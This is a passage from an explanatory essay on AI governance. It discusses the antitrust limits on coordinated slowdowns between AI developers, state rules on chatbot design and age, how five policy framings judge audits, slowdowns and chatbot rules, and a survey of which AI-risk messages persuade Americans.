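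Anthropic's six-week delay looks like voluntary pausing, provided Anthropic had no understanding with its rivals. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence and start assisting it, but the legality of this promise is more doubtful. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but that assisting a rival would probably require the rival's consent, which might turn the promise into an illegal agreement.

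Amodei wants the government to give leading developers antitrust waivers, while Altman says companies don't need to wait for a waiver to work on safety. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such an important technology. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest in the matter, but the danger is real. In Felstead's example, two leading developers agree on a minimum price for their safest models to fund safety research. Customers would pay more, and some might buy a cheaper, less safe model instead.

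Cooperation short of a pause carries less legal risk, though companies still have to be careful about sharing commercial secrets. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety evaluations on each other's models. They tested only models they had already released, so the exercise could not have prevented a dangerous release.

### Design and age rules for chatbots

Congress has not passed a general AI law, but state legislatures have acted on narrower subjects, including chatbots and automated decisions. A rule on chatbot design might require the chatbot to bring in a person when a user talks about suicide, or forbid it to discourage a child from talking to family. A rule on age might bar younger users or require parental consent.

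These rules address a harm that people can already describe in detail, but their effect depends on how they are written. Adam Raine was 16, so a minimum age of 15, which the European Commission proposed for social networking accounts, would not have kept him from using ChatGPT. A good rule on chatbot design would protect both teenagers like him and lonely adults. Age checks also require people to reveal personal information, and a badly drafted rule could take a helpful chatbot away from someone with nobody else to talk to.

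A rule for all companies could also relieve competitive pressure. A company could set limits without fearing that users would leave for a rival's more agreeable chatbot, though they could still switch to open-weight models that they run on their own computers.

Chatbot rules may do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, though supporters can point to two indirect benefits. Officials would gain experience regulating AI, as Baum hopes, and companies would have to pay for more of the harm they cause. According to Duball, Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Such claims give a company a reason to take care with chatbots, but hardly any reason to guard against model theft or an AI takeover. Under the accumulative hypothesis, chatbot rules would reduce existential risk only if dependence on chatbots weakened society's ability to recover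 from shocks, and there is little evidence of that so far.

### Where the framings lead to different choices

A person who adopts one of the five framings would probably judge the three policies as follows.

| Framing | Audits and incident reports | Coordinated slowdown | Chatbot rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present against future | Yes, with disputes over what to test | Mainly for those who put the future first | Mainly for those who put the present first |
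| A race to be won | Yes, if rivals do not see the results | No, unless China slows down too | Only if they do not delay developers |
| Benefit to society | Yes | Depends on which benefits it delays | Yes |
| Same measure, different reasons | Yes, if the tests are specific | Perhaps, until the sides disagree on when to resume | Only in exchange for something else |
| Competition as common cause | Yes, for every competitor | Yes, preferably by law | Yes, where rivalry shaped the design |

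Audits have support under every framing, which makes them a sensible place to begin but does not show that they work. People may agree on audits partly because nobody has yet decided what an auditor is allowed to examine or what happens when a model fails. Once a failed audit could delay a release, people who want to win the AI race might withdraw their support.

A slowdown causes the sharpest disagreement, even among people who accept the same facts. When competitors are close, people who want to win see a reason to hurry, while people who think competition is the problem see a reason to seek an agreement. Amodei tries to satisfy both groups by arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. His argument is more convincing if China also slows down, because the American lead in released models is only a few months.

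People who support a slowdown for different reasons may also disagree about when it should end. Someone worried about loss of control could want it to last until researchers can reliably detect a misaligned model, while someone worried about jobs could want it to last until displaced workers have retrained. A model might pass its safety tests years before the workers are ready, and the alliance would then break up. Its members could make this less likely by agreeing on the conditions for resuming development before the slowdown begins.

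Chatbot rules are the clearest example of a measure that one side wants much more than the other. Someone who mainly fears extinction could vote for these rules, without pretending that they would prevent it, in return for support for audits of frontier developers. This is the kind of trade Baum has in mind.

### What persuades people and what ranks risks

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling.

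Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came second and were the most consistent. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health scored low partly because of one unpopular, poorly worded message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

Forcing people to choose between messages prevents them from calling every one important, but it measures only relative appeal. If all 18 messages made people eager to act, one theme would still come last. Choosing a message in a survey also takes less effort than writing to a representative. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected political action with the danger to their own work. The survey took place eleven months before Coxon's resignation brought extinction into the headlines, so the ranking of themes may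 have changed.

Trippenbach and colleagues regard extinction as a real danger. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they expect concern about everyday harms to create demand for measures that also reduce the larger risks. They did not try to measure how large each risk is. Several of them work for organizations that want to build public pressure for AI regulation.

Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation of what persuades people also shows why persuasiveness is a poor guide to ranking priorities. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. The researchers acknowledge that publicity about Adam Raine may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are, and they recommend vivid stories of this kind for that reason. Nobody can give an example of human extinction, so a message about it is harder to make persuasive whether the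 probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million.

A persuasive message can still be about a large risk. The experts in the Delphi study, for example, counted inequality and unemployment among the possible causes of a catastrophe. But the popularity of messages about jobs isn't evidence about the risk in the way that the experts' estimates are, despite their weaknesses. A campaign group could reasonably use the popular messages in its advertising while using estimates of severity and tractability to decide what to work on.

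Successful advertising could make this division of labor fail. Voters who respond to a message about children may be satisfied with an age limit, and legislators could then leave frontier developers unaudited. Trippenbach and colleagues tested whether messages appeal to people, but not whether they affect support for other policies. A follow-up experiment could show some people a message about children and others no message, then ask both groups whether they support audits for dangerous capabilities.
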